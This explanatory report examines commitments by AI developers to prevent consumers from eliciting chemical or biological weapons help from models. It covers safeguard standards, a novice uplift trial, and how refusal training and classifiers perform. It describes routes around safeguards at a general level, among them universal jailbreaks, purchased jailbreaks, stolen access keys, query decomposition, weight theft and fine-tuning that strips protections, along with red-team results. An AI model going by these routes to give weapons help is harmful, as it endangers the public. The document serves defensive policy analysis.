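# Preventing Consumers from Eliciting Weapons Assistance from AI Models: The Safeguard Requirement and Its Verification

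## The commitment, the threat it addresses and the terms it uses

Several developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have promised to restrict what the public can get out of a model once it becomes good enough to help with weapons of mass destruction. In Holden Karnofsky's (2024) version of this commitment, from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, if a model can walk a novice through constructing such a weapon, its developer must ensure that consumers have no easy way to elicit that help. Eliciting help means getting the model to produce it, by asking plainly or by getting round its safeguards. A consumer is anyone who can use the model through a generally available product or interface without vetting. The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN),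 though most of the discussion concerns chemical and biological weapons.

Karnofsky's conditional is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated protections must be in place, with delay if they are not. He calls the triggering capability a tripwire, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls it a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind had its own by mid-2024. Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same promise. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the condition to stay unmet and the promise to require only testing.

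Karnofsky has a stake in the idea. He helped develop it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He did not copy his example from any one company's policy, and he gives more detail than the one-line version. The developer may deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain a copy. "No easy way" and "reliably fail" are different standards, so the commitment can be read in more than one way.

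### An expert adviser for anyone

The danger is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons production. Karnofsky thinks that a person with the right training could make some chemical and biological weapons on a fairly modest budget and without especially rare materials. Such a person might also be able to coach a relative novice remotely through an ongoing exchange of questions, pictures and video. He argues that the scarcity of these experts protects the public at present, since few people have the training and fewer still also want to use it this way. He cites an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that roughly 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model as good as the expert would end the scarcity, because everyone with access to the model would have an expert adviser.

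Karnofsky's illustrative attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise or experience. The model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice gives this person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, "for instance, greater than 10 percent". Karnofsky gives both sets of numbers in footnotes, as examples. The 10 percent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so ten attempts at that rate would yield one success on average. How many people would try is a separate unknown. He illustrates the scale of a catastrophe with the Covid-19 pandemic, which caused an estimated $13.8 trillion loss in economic output by 2024.

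Company policies assume slightly different attackers. OpenAI's December 2023 wording for its "high" level referred to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, which is a little more knowledge than Karnofsky's attacker has. Google DeepMind wrote of a "non-expert" whom the model significantly helps to develop known biological threats. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) sets a separate threshold for a model that raises a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of a top expert team, and notes that safeguards might then have to withstand state-backed attackers. The commitment about consumers and novices applies to the lower threshold, which covers known weapons.

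The argument has weaknesses, and Karnofsky acknowledges most of them. Experts dispute how easily a trained individual could make a biological weapon. When he wrote, researchers were still testing whether remote advice is enough for a novice to make one. Tight controls on key materials, such as made-to-order DNA, might also stop an attacker who had good advice from a model.

There is some historical evidence for the threat, though it does not show a novice at work. Several people working on biological risk, interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Karnofsky cites the same group for the effort and money it spent on harder weapons projects that failed. We can only guess whether a good adviser would have rescued those projects.

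More recent cases involve AI directly. The Irish Times also describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, in part to design explosive devices. This is evidence that violent groups will consult chatbots, though in this case the weapons were conventional. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several accounts whose biological work could have supported weapons development. It had counted about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days of activity. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the people in Anthropic's detailed case studies were "working scientists", and the company could not be certain that they meant harm. Their expertise makes them very different from an amateur with $50,000.

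### Front door and back door

In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), speaking as METR's policy director, compared the two ways to reach a dangerous capability to the front and back doors of a house. Someone who comes in by the front door uses the model as the developer offers it, and the protection is a strong assurance that the model will refuse. Someone who comes in by the back door steals the model's weights (the learned numerical parameters that make up the model), runs them privately and trains the refusals away. Anthropic makes the same distinction, calling the two kinds of protection deployment measures and security controls.

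The promise about consumers concerns what they can get from a model by prompting it, but it also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. Even a model that no prompt could trick would give no protection once an attacker held the weights and could retrain it. Where a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this. Securing weights resembles ordinary information security with a few additions. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a preliminary limit on the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are very large, so a thief would need to move a great deal of data and would be easier to catch. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, at the end of November 2026, the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen the safeguards around its weights.

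The oldest safeguard against misuse by consumers is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes the model help anyway. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that certain patterns of dialogue would get models to cooperate with nearly any task, and that nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse almost everything. Developers have since added classifiers, which are separate models, or small detectors inside the main one, used to decide whether to allow an exchange. One drawback of classifiers is false positives, which are legitimate exchanges that they wrongly flag or block.

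A universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain, is more dangerous than a trick that extracts one fact and then stops working. Building a weapon takes a long series of answers, so a single fact is of limited use to a novice. When Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in 2025, it aimed them at universal jailbreaks and at help with extended, end-to-end weapons work. It said they were not meant to stop narrower jailbreaks or to hide single facts that are commonly available. A journalist or researcher who gets a chatbot to produce one forbidden-looking sentence has therefore not necessarily shown that the safeguards failed to do what they were designed for.

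Uplift is how much a person's chance of success rises with the model's help, compared with the other tools that person has. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what a search engine would have found adds nothing to the danger. Painter reported that companies drafting these policies often asked METR whether the available tests measured any increase over what people could already do with the pre-AI internet. Red-teaming is the authorised attempt to defeat a system's safeguards in order to measure them. In Karnofsky's account, a red team certifies the safeguards as sufficient only if it has tried to elicit the dangerous behaviour and failed.

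### The models that developers treat as over the threshold

In September 2024 Karnofsky judged that even the best models probably could not yet give this kind of help. In May 2025 Anthropic acted as though one might when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. It had cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for release without them. Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4's abilities required the new tier, but its policy calls for the stronger protections both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. This puts much more of the burden of proof on the developer than Karnofsky's sentence does, in which the protections follow from an ability that the model has.

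OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a browser and other software. The company treated the system as "high" in biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. In August, Google's nearest equivalent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the early-warning level that Google sets below its CBRN threshold.

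Anthropic has since split its threshold in two. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, who closely resembles Karnofsky's novice, to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. The company's model summaries (Anthropic, 2026) and the reports that accompany each release place a whole product line between the two thresholds.

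| Model | Release | Developer | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic | Undetermined; stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated as "high" as a precaution |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Google | Early-warning level reached |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1; judged below CB-2, with less confidence than before |
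| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |

Haiku 5.5 may be the most telling row, because it is Anthropic's small, fast model for high-volume work, yet it carries a classification that the company was unsure its flagship needed seventeen months earlier. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November, as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is widely available but blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5, while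 organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 appeared the same month. Some of the tests that Turner (2026) highlights in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* cover much more than the ability to coach a novice, including one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

The words "treated as" in the table are literal. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, and it describes the classification as conservative. For Haiku 5.5, it relied on automated tests alone, without human participants. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, and that it was less sure about the uplift to people who already have expertise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic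 blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company now believes Opus 4, the subject of its first precaution, could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research. If that is right, the safeguards of May 2025 were in place before the danger arose, as a precaution should be.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the judgement about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

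### What a laboratory trial found

Karnofsky described an experiment that would settle the matter for novices. Researchers would give determined, reasonably talented people without expertise some money, basic equipment and a model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had the same task and resources but no model. Because this experiment is too dangerous to run, he suggested substituting harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. In the summer of 2025, a team based at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a trial.

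*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the laboratory side of constructing a virus. They received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or teacher. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

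Model access made no detectable difference on the main endpoint, completion of the three core tasks. Four people with model access succeeded (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent). Because so few succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. That is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

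Other measures suggest some benefit. In cell culture, the most routine of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that model access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they registered in advance.

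The participants' habits help explain the gap between these results and the models' high scores on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to the model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. On the task that required exact specifications, the models frequently got them wrong, and a novice would have trouble noticing the errors.

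The trial's 5.2 percent success rate cannot show whether even these models fall above or below Karnofsky's 10 percent line, because four successes in 77 are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. The trial also differed from Karnofsky's scenario in some ways that made success harder and others that made it easier. The participants had 156 scheduled hours in the laboratory and four hours of training in how to use a model, while Karnofsky's attacker has six months and a motive. But the participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks that they never had to combine into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

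The larger limit is that the trial included no model released after August 2025. It therefore did not cover Mythos 5, Opus 5 or 5.5, GPT-6.2, or the other 2026 models that developers now release under the stronger safeguards. The trial opened with Anthropic's Claude 4 models (Opus and Sonnet), Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4 family, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 was added on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

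## How strict the requirement is under different readings

When a developer treats a model as over the threshold, the commitment requires the developer to leave consumers no easy way to elicit weapons help from it. On the weakest reading, the developer could comply by training the model to refuse plain requests, while on the strongest it would have to ensure that nobody could ever get the help by any route. Anthropic did not claim to meet that standard when it introduced its stronger safeguards in 2025, and it expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks. The readings worth arguing about lie between these two and differ over who counts as a consumer, what makes a way easy, and how much help is too much.

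### Consumers, ease and the help that counts

The requirement covers consumers, meaning people who can use a model without being vetted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, has a similar scope because it applies its main test to "generally accessible systems". One borderline case is access through another company's product or cloud service, which is how many people reach a model. Anthropic required itself to document how its models would meet the same criteria there. Another is fine-tuning, where a developer lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Anthropic warned that the safeguards might not pass testing if untrusted users had unmoderated fine-tuning, because they could probably use it to bypass or remove the protections. A developer that sells fine-tuning to the public therefore has to treat it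 as a way consumers could get weapons assistance.

The requirement concerns consumers who are novices at weapons work, but they may still be very good with computers. Many people with the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's threshold could become skilled jailbreakers.

Ease is harder to define, because its possible measures give different results. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an earlier set of the company's classifiers. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Karnofsky's attacker has six months and perhaps $50,000, and 50 hours is about 5 percent of six months' full-time work. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting universal jailbreaks.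 The top reward is $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. An attacker who could hire someone at that rate would have nearly half the budget left.

The route seems to take a manageable amount of time and money, but few people seem to have the skill for it. Only about 1 in 85 of those who passed the first question finished the set, and the 50-hour average leaves out everyone who gave up or failed. Hours of expert labour may also become a poor measure of the effort required. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September that year. An attacker with a comparable tool would replace some of the labour with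 computing time and might need much less skill.

Public availability can override all of these measures. Finding a universal jailbreak takes talent, but once somebody publishes one, others may need to do little more than follow instructions. Harmful assistance can also become easy to get without a jailbreak if safeguards fail. Anthropic judged a period when its output classifiers failed and the model answered harmful queries to be somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was circulating.

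Both of Karnofsky's versions of the commitment concern a course of advice, so a single answer would breach neither unless it gave the novice most of the help they needed. Anthropic similarly assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

An example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a classifier randomly lets through 1 in 100 dangerous requests. Someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer, so a developer that tests only single requests learns little about persistent attackers. But the same person would need about 3,000 requests to collect 30 answers, which gives the developer many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works on question after question. Real jailbreaks fall between these cases. In Anthropic's challenge, the successful contestants needed at least three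 more hours to get the eighth answer after getting the first seven.

The requirement's strictness also depends on the baseline for measuring what a model's help adds, and Anthropic has used more than one. Its 2025 policy refers to an increase in the ability to cause harm "relative to other available tools", while a footnote to the safeguards report uses the tools that existed in 2023 as the baseline. The gap between these baselines widens over time. If a rival releases a model that gives the same help, Anthropic's model adds less under the policy's wording, because an attacker has another tool available. The release does not change what Anthropic must do under the 2023 baseline, which is the stricter reading and the one the company chose.

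### No easy way and reliable failure

A model can meet Karnofsky's short version of the requirement, "no easy ways", even if a few gifted people break the model every month, as long as breaking it stays hard. Under his detailed version, a determined actor must "reliably fail", so a developer doesn't meet the requirement if a noticeable share of people trying their best get through, however much trouble they had.

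Karnofsky gives no figure for "reliably", and the choice of figure matters. If 1,000 determined people try in some period, 99 percent of them fail to get the advice, and those who get it have a 10 percent chance of success (Karnofsky's example figure), then ten people get the advice and, on average, one of them carries out an attack. If 99.9 percent fail, the average drops to one attack in ten such periods. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people would try. But a high success rate for the safeguard might still be too low for a catastrophic weapon, or might be ample if only five people in the world are trying.

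Failing to meet the stricter version also has more serious consequences. Karnofsky adds that a developer that cannot put the protections in place should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Under "no easy ways", a developer could argue that a newly discovered route does not breach the requirement because it is hard.

### Anthropic's reading of its own standard

Anthropic has published the fullest account of what a developer thinks it promised. Its 2025 policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability for any model at the threshold. To show this, the company had to meet seven criteria. Five required it to map the threats, build several layers of defence, run red-teaming, find and fix compromises promptly, and state in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. The other two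 covered vetted users with reduced safeguards and models running on a partner's systems.

The red-teaming criterion is the closest to Karnofsky's stricter version. Anthropic had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophe. Because of the word "consistently", a single lucky answer would not count as a failure. Anthropic also had to fix compromises fast enough to keep the overall system from meaningfully helping an adversary. This criterion makes the requirement less strict, since it seems to assume that some jailbreaks will occur.

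In the safeguards report, Anthropic acknowledged "multiple ways to reasonably interpret" its standard. It chose to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It considered the clearest path by far to be a universal jailbreak that an attacker could find with an ordinary internet search and that left the model's answers detailed and accurate enough to help. Anthropic called such a jailbreak "highly effective". When it first made the promise, almost anyone could get and use universal jailbreaks for AI models, and it described its safety target as ending this easy access.

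It considered other routes and judged them unlikely:

- An attacker might find a universal jailbreak alone, but would have to do so well before the bounty hunters and the people who post jailbreaks in public.
- An attacker might buy one on a black market. The seller would then have to keep it from everyone who might report it, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection.
- An attacker might pose as a vetted customer or steal such a customer's access key.
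- Someone might steal the model's weights, either for private use or to offer an unprotected copy to others.
- An attacker might piece the help together from questions that look harmless. Anthropic said that it had designed its classifiers to block this too.

The exclusion of single, commonly available facts follows from the same assumptions about the attacker, and so does a less familiar limit on the classifiers' protection. Anthropic built the classifiers around particular approaches to these weapons, and it acknowledged that protection was lower against other approaches and against threats that need only a little guidance. Under its own reading, the company could therefore meet the requirement even if consumers could get some kinds of dangerous help more easily than others.

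Anthropic declined to set a numerical target. It argued that the chance of AI helping someone carry out such an attack has not yet been established empirically, and that nobody can confidently quantify the expected damage either. The policy separately explains that it sets no red-teaming pass mark, such as a number of hours, because a principled one would depend on the developer's other defences. A developer that notices and closes jailbreaks within a day can tolerate easier ones than a developer that takes a month.

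Anthropic also described two stricter readings that it did not adopt. Under the first, a developer must guard against every path to harm, including very unlikely ones. Under the second, its safeguards must be 100 percent effective against the paths it has identified. Anthropic argued that its policy never included a standard that strict, and that the provisions on monitoring and fixing were written on the assumption that someone would challenge the defences. It also cited the policy's general principle that precautions should be proportional and iterative. It argued that the drawbacks of extraordinarily restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits, and that such measures could draw effort away from other work on reducing risk.

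Most of this is reasonable, but the two rejected readings are both extreme, and a developer can decline them and still be held to a stricter standard than significant obstacles. It might promise, for instance, that fewer than one skilled attacker in a hundred would succeed within 200 hours. The lack of statistics on catastrophes is a good reason not to set a target for catastrophes, but a weaker reason not to set one for the safeguards, since red teams can measure hours and success rates, and Anthropic had just done so. The argument about monitoring is a better defence, though a company could answer it by setting a combined target for how hard jailbreaks are to find and how long they last. In the same report, Anthropic estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available no more than one day in every five to ten, but it offered this as an expectation rather than a limit it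 had to keep.

The company was also interpreting its own promise in the month it released the model the promise covered. Under the policy, a company officer was responsible for judgement calls about what the policy meant. That does not make the reading wrong, but an outsider can reasonably ask whether a company with a model waiting for release would have chosen a stricter one.

### Changes of wording

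Anthropic's promise is now worded more in terms of outcomes than particular measures. The 2023 version, as Karnofsky quotes it, called for "strong misuse prevention measures", including maximum times for responding to jailbreaks. In October 2024 the company replaced these specifics with an overall standard and criteria for meeting it. It described its planned technical layers separately, on its policy updates page, and called those descriptions non-binding.

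The third version, in February 2026, made a more fundamental change. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that it might be unable to implement the protections for more capable models without collective action. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

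Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July 2026, includes a table with an industry-wide recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its weights. Part of that argument will probably be a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because of the word "sustainably", safeguards can meet this standard even if a jailbreak works for a weekend, although anyone who has the jailbreak that weekend might well get around them easily.

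Anthropic's own plan instead uses an earlier set of classifiers as the baseline. The company says that it will keep or improve its existing protections, with classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which check what users type and what the model answers. It expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard but says that it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting. The earlier classifiers give outsiders something definite to compare against, but a classifier that was only as robust could protect less well in practice once attackers have better tools, and it would be guarding a more capable model.

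Two smaller changes affect which behaviour counts. The 2025 threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the equivalent row in version 3.4 covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". In the row for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards good enough that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers "would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models", which is very close to Karnofsky's stricter form. This recommendation is part of its advice to the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. Its own plan for that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider set of uses.

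OpenAI initially worded its rule differently in its December 2023 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it: "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". "Post-mitigation" means with the safeguards in place, so OpenAI had to assess how dangerous the protected model was rather than how good the safeguards were. The strictness of such a rule depends on the tester, because someone who asks plainly and someone who spends 50 hours on a jailbreak could give the same model very different scores.

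Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser. It listed mitigations and let the company decide, case by case, which ones suited a model at a given capability level. If a model reached a warning level before suitable protections were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protocols. Both wordings date from before either company had released a model it treated as at or near the threshold.

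### A 50-hour jailbreak, first private and then public

Suppose an expert spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as good as the model would give without safeguards. The expert keeps the method secret for some weeks, then posts it online. The table shows whether the developer still complies at each stage.

| Reading | Expert keeps it private | Expert posts it online |
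|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: "no easy ways" | Complies | Fails at once |
| Karnofsky: determined actors "reliably fail" | Fails if enough determined actors could find or buy such a method | Fails at once |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy criteria | Arguable; depends on what resources are "realistic" | Fails unless the fix comes promptly enough |
| Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report | Complies | Complies if such postings are rare and short-lived |
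| Anthropic, 2026 industry-wide recommendation | Probably complies | Fails if the method goes on working |
| 100 percent effectiveness, which Anthropic declined | Fails | Fails |

In the private stage, how the readings differ depends on who the expert is. If the expert is a bounty hunter who soon reports the method, the developer can fix the weakness before anyone misuses it. If the expert intends to build a weapon, or sells the method to someone who does, a determined actor has already succeeded. The developer would still comply with "no easy ways", because almost no consumer could have found the method. This is an awkward result for the short version and suggests that Karnofsky's longer version is closer to the promise's purpose.

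At the public stage, the same method takes users minutes instead of 50 hours. It has become easy even though the model and its classifiers have not changed. A developer therefore cannot establish compliance once, before release, because a jailbreak published later can end it. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning of a jailbreak, but that attacks exposing deeper weaknesses may take weeks or months to fix. Under the reading in Anthropic's safeguards report, a ten-day gap is tolerable if such gaps are uncommon, because a novice who needs months of guidance would lose access partway through. Under Karnofsky's short form, the developer is in breach on each of those ten days.

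### The argument over strictness

One argument for the lenient reading is that a standard no developer can meet would amount to a ban on capable models, and Karnofsky offered the commitment as a way to reduce risk without slowing development unnecessarily. Another is that stricter safeguards burden legitimate users, since students, doctors and vaccine researchers ask most of the questions that an overly strict biology classifier would block. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to catch variations on known attacks, the false positive rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, which Anthropic hoped to reduce with more harmless training examples. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives, and it acknowledged that they might be less robust as a result. Fable 5.2 passes most biology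 research tasks to an older model, which gives some idea of how much usefulness a developer may give up for caution.

Anthropic also argues in its 2026 policy that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the public could end up less safe. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, and it is more about pausing than about the meaning of "easy". It is still relevant because the strict reading requires a developer that cannot meet the standard to withhold its model.

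The case for the strict reading starts from the size of the harm. Blocking 99 percent of attempts prevents most of the harm from ordinary fraud or abuse, but when a weapon could kill on the scale of a pandemic, the remaining 1 percent may cause nearly all the damage, and nobody can undo the attack afterwards. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak is also not a stable protection, because one person can find a method and publish it, even without meaning any harm. A developer that relies on this difficulty therefore depends on everyone who finds a jailbreak to report it or keep quiet.

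An attacker also keeps any answers obtained before a jailbreak is closed. How much this matters depends on whether a novice needs sustained guidance, and the disagreement between the strict and lenient readings is largely about that assumption. If a novice needs help for months, brief openings are nearly harmless and the lenient reading protects the public about as well as the strict one. But if a novice could get a good plan in an afternoon and carry it out without the model, every brief opening matters. Anthropic raised this second possibility and said it could not confidently judge how likely it was. It "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis, but maintained that its classifiers reduce the risk from them too.

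Anthropic made that choice in May 2025 and committed to watching for changes in how long an attacker would need access to a model. By February 2026, it was contrasting the chat interfaces of 2023 with models that browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own. If a model does more with each request, an attacker may need fewer requests to do the same damage, which would make it harder to defend a reading that tolerates brief periods of access.

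## Refusal training and the filters around the model

Refusal training changes the model itself, while classifiers are filters around it that check each exchange and cut it off if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI use both for models they treat as over the capability threshold.

### Training the model to decline

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers train it to refuse in a later stage. In one common method, the developer gives the model harmful requests paired with the refusals it should produce. In another, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a scoring system rewards the ones the developer prefers, which are refusals for dangerous requests and helpful answers for ordinary ones. Both methods adjust the model's weights a little at a time until the preferred answers become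 much more likely.

Refusal training changes what the model tends to write, but the model's knowledge of biology stays in its weights. The model is most likely to refuse requests that resemble the training examples, and it may still answer a request that differs enough from them.

Newer models reason before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach its models to produce a long chain of thought first, which lets them follow specific policies it has set. The benefit should be greatest for requests unlike any in the training examples. A model that has only learned to imitate will treat such a request like the nearest example it has met, while a model that works through the policy can consider whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, however odd the wording. But the attacker is talking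 to the same model that does the reasoning, so misleading the model about the purpose of a request may mislead its reasoning as well.

The model can also give a partial answer instead of refusing or fully complying. OpenAI's tests score what it calls safe completions. An answer passes if neither its content nor any action the model takes along the way breaks the safety policy, so a careful partial answer counts as a success. Asked about a dangerous virus, for example, a model might explain how the disease spreads and how hospitals treat it but leave out anything about producing it. This suits biology because a nursing student and Karnofsky's attacker could send the same question and the model cannot tell them apart. Judging the answer's content avoids having to guess the motive. However, many harmless partial answers may together reveal more than any one of them does.

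OpenAI reports that Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer legitimate ones. Part of the improvement comes from training on jailbreaks written by other models. To check that Astra could also resist attackers it had not trained against, OpenAI took half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker kept out of training. A harder test used attackers that read each reply and adapted over several turns, and a model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which OpenAI ran without its production filters to measure the model alone.

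How readily the model refuses can also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a trained-in setting that makes Astra more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, across a wider range of dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications).

### Why refusals alone fell short

According to Anthropic, widely known universal jailbreaks could still get past the refusals of most AI models in May 2025. A developer that relied on refusals alone would therefore have failed even the weaker of Karnofsky's standards, "no easy ways".

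Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the model's refusals did little to stop determined attackers. They ran a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise against versions of the same model with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model, the version without safeguards, would normally give.

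Even the helpful-only model gave such answers to only about 16 percent of the prompts, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to disguise them. Refusal training reduced the figure to about 14 percent. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The red-teamers had been attacking a model with both refusal training and classifiers, so the sample does not obviously favour either kind of protection.

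The gap was even wider in an automated test on chemical weapons, for which Sharma and colleagues kept only jailbreak attempts that worked on a helpful-only model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 percent of these attempts with refusal training alone and over 95 percent with classifiers added. Refusal training has improved since that 2024 model, but OpenAI does not rely on it alone for Astra either. The company says the classifiers and other safeguards in its products make harmful help much harder to get than tests of the model alone would suggest.

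A separate classifier could plausibly do better. It doesn't have to be helpful, so it has no competing goal for an attacker to exploit. It returns a score rather than a reply, which gives the attacker much less to work with. The developer can also retrain it without changing the main model. With both in place, an attacker needs a single prompt that gets past the classifier and also gets the model to answer.

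### Constitutional Classifiers, step by step

Constitutional Classifiers are named for the written rules, or constitution, that Anthropic uses to train them. In the version Sharma and colleagues published, the rules were two lists in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list included acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. For the filters on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and borderline uses that could be permissible but are also relevant to weapons. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden material tends to treat anything on the same subject as forbidden.

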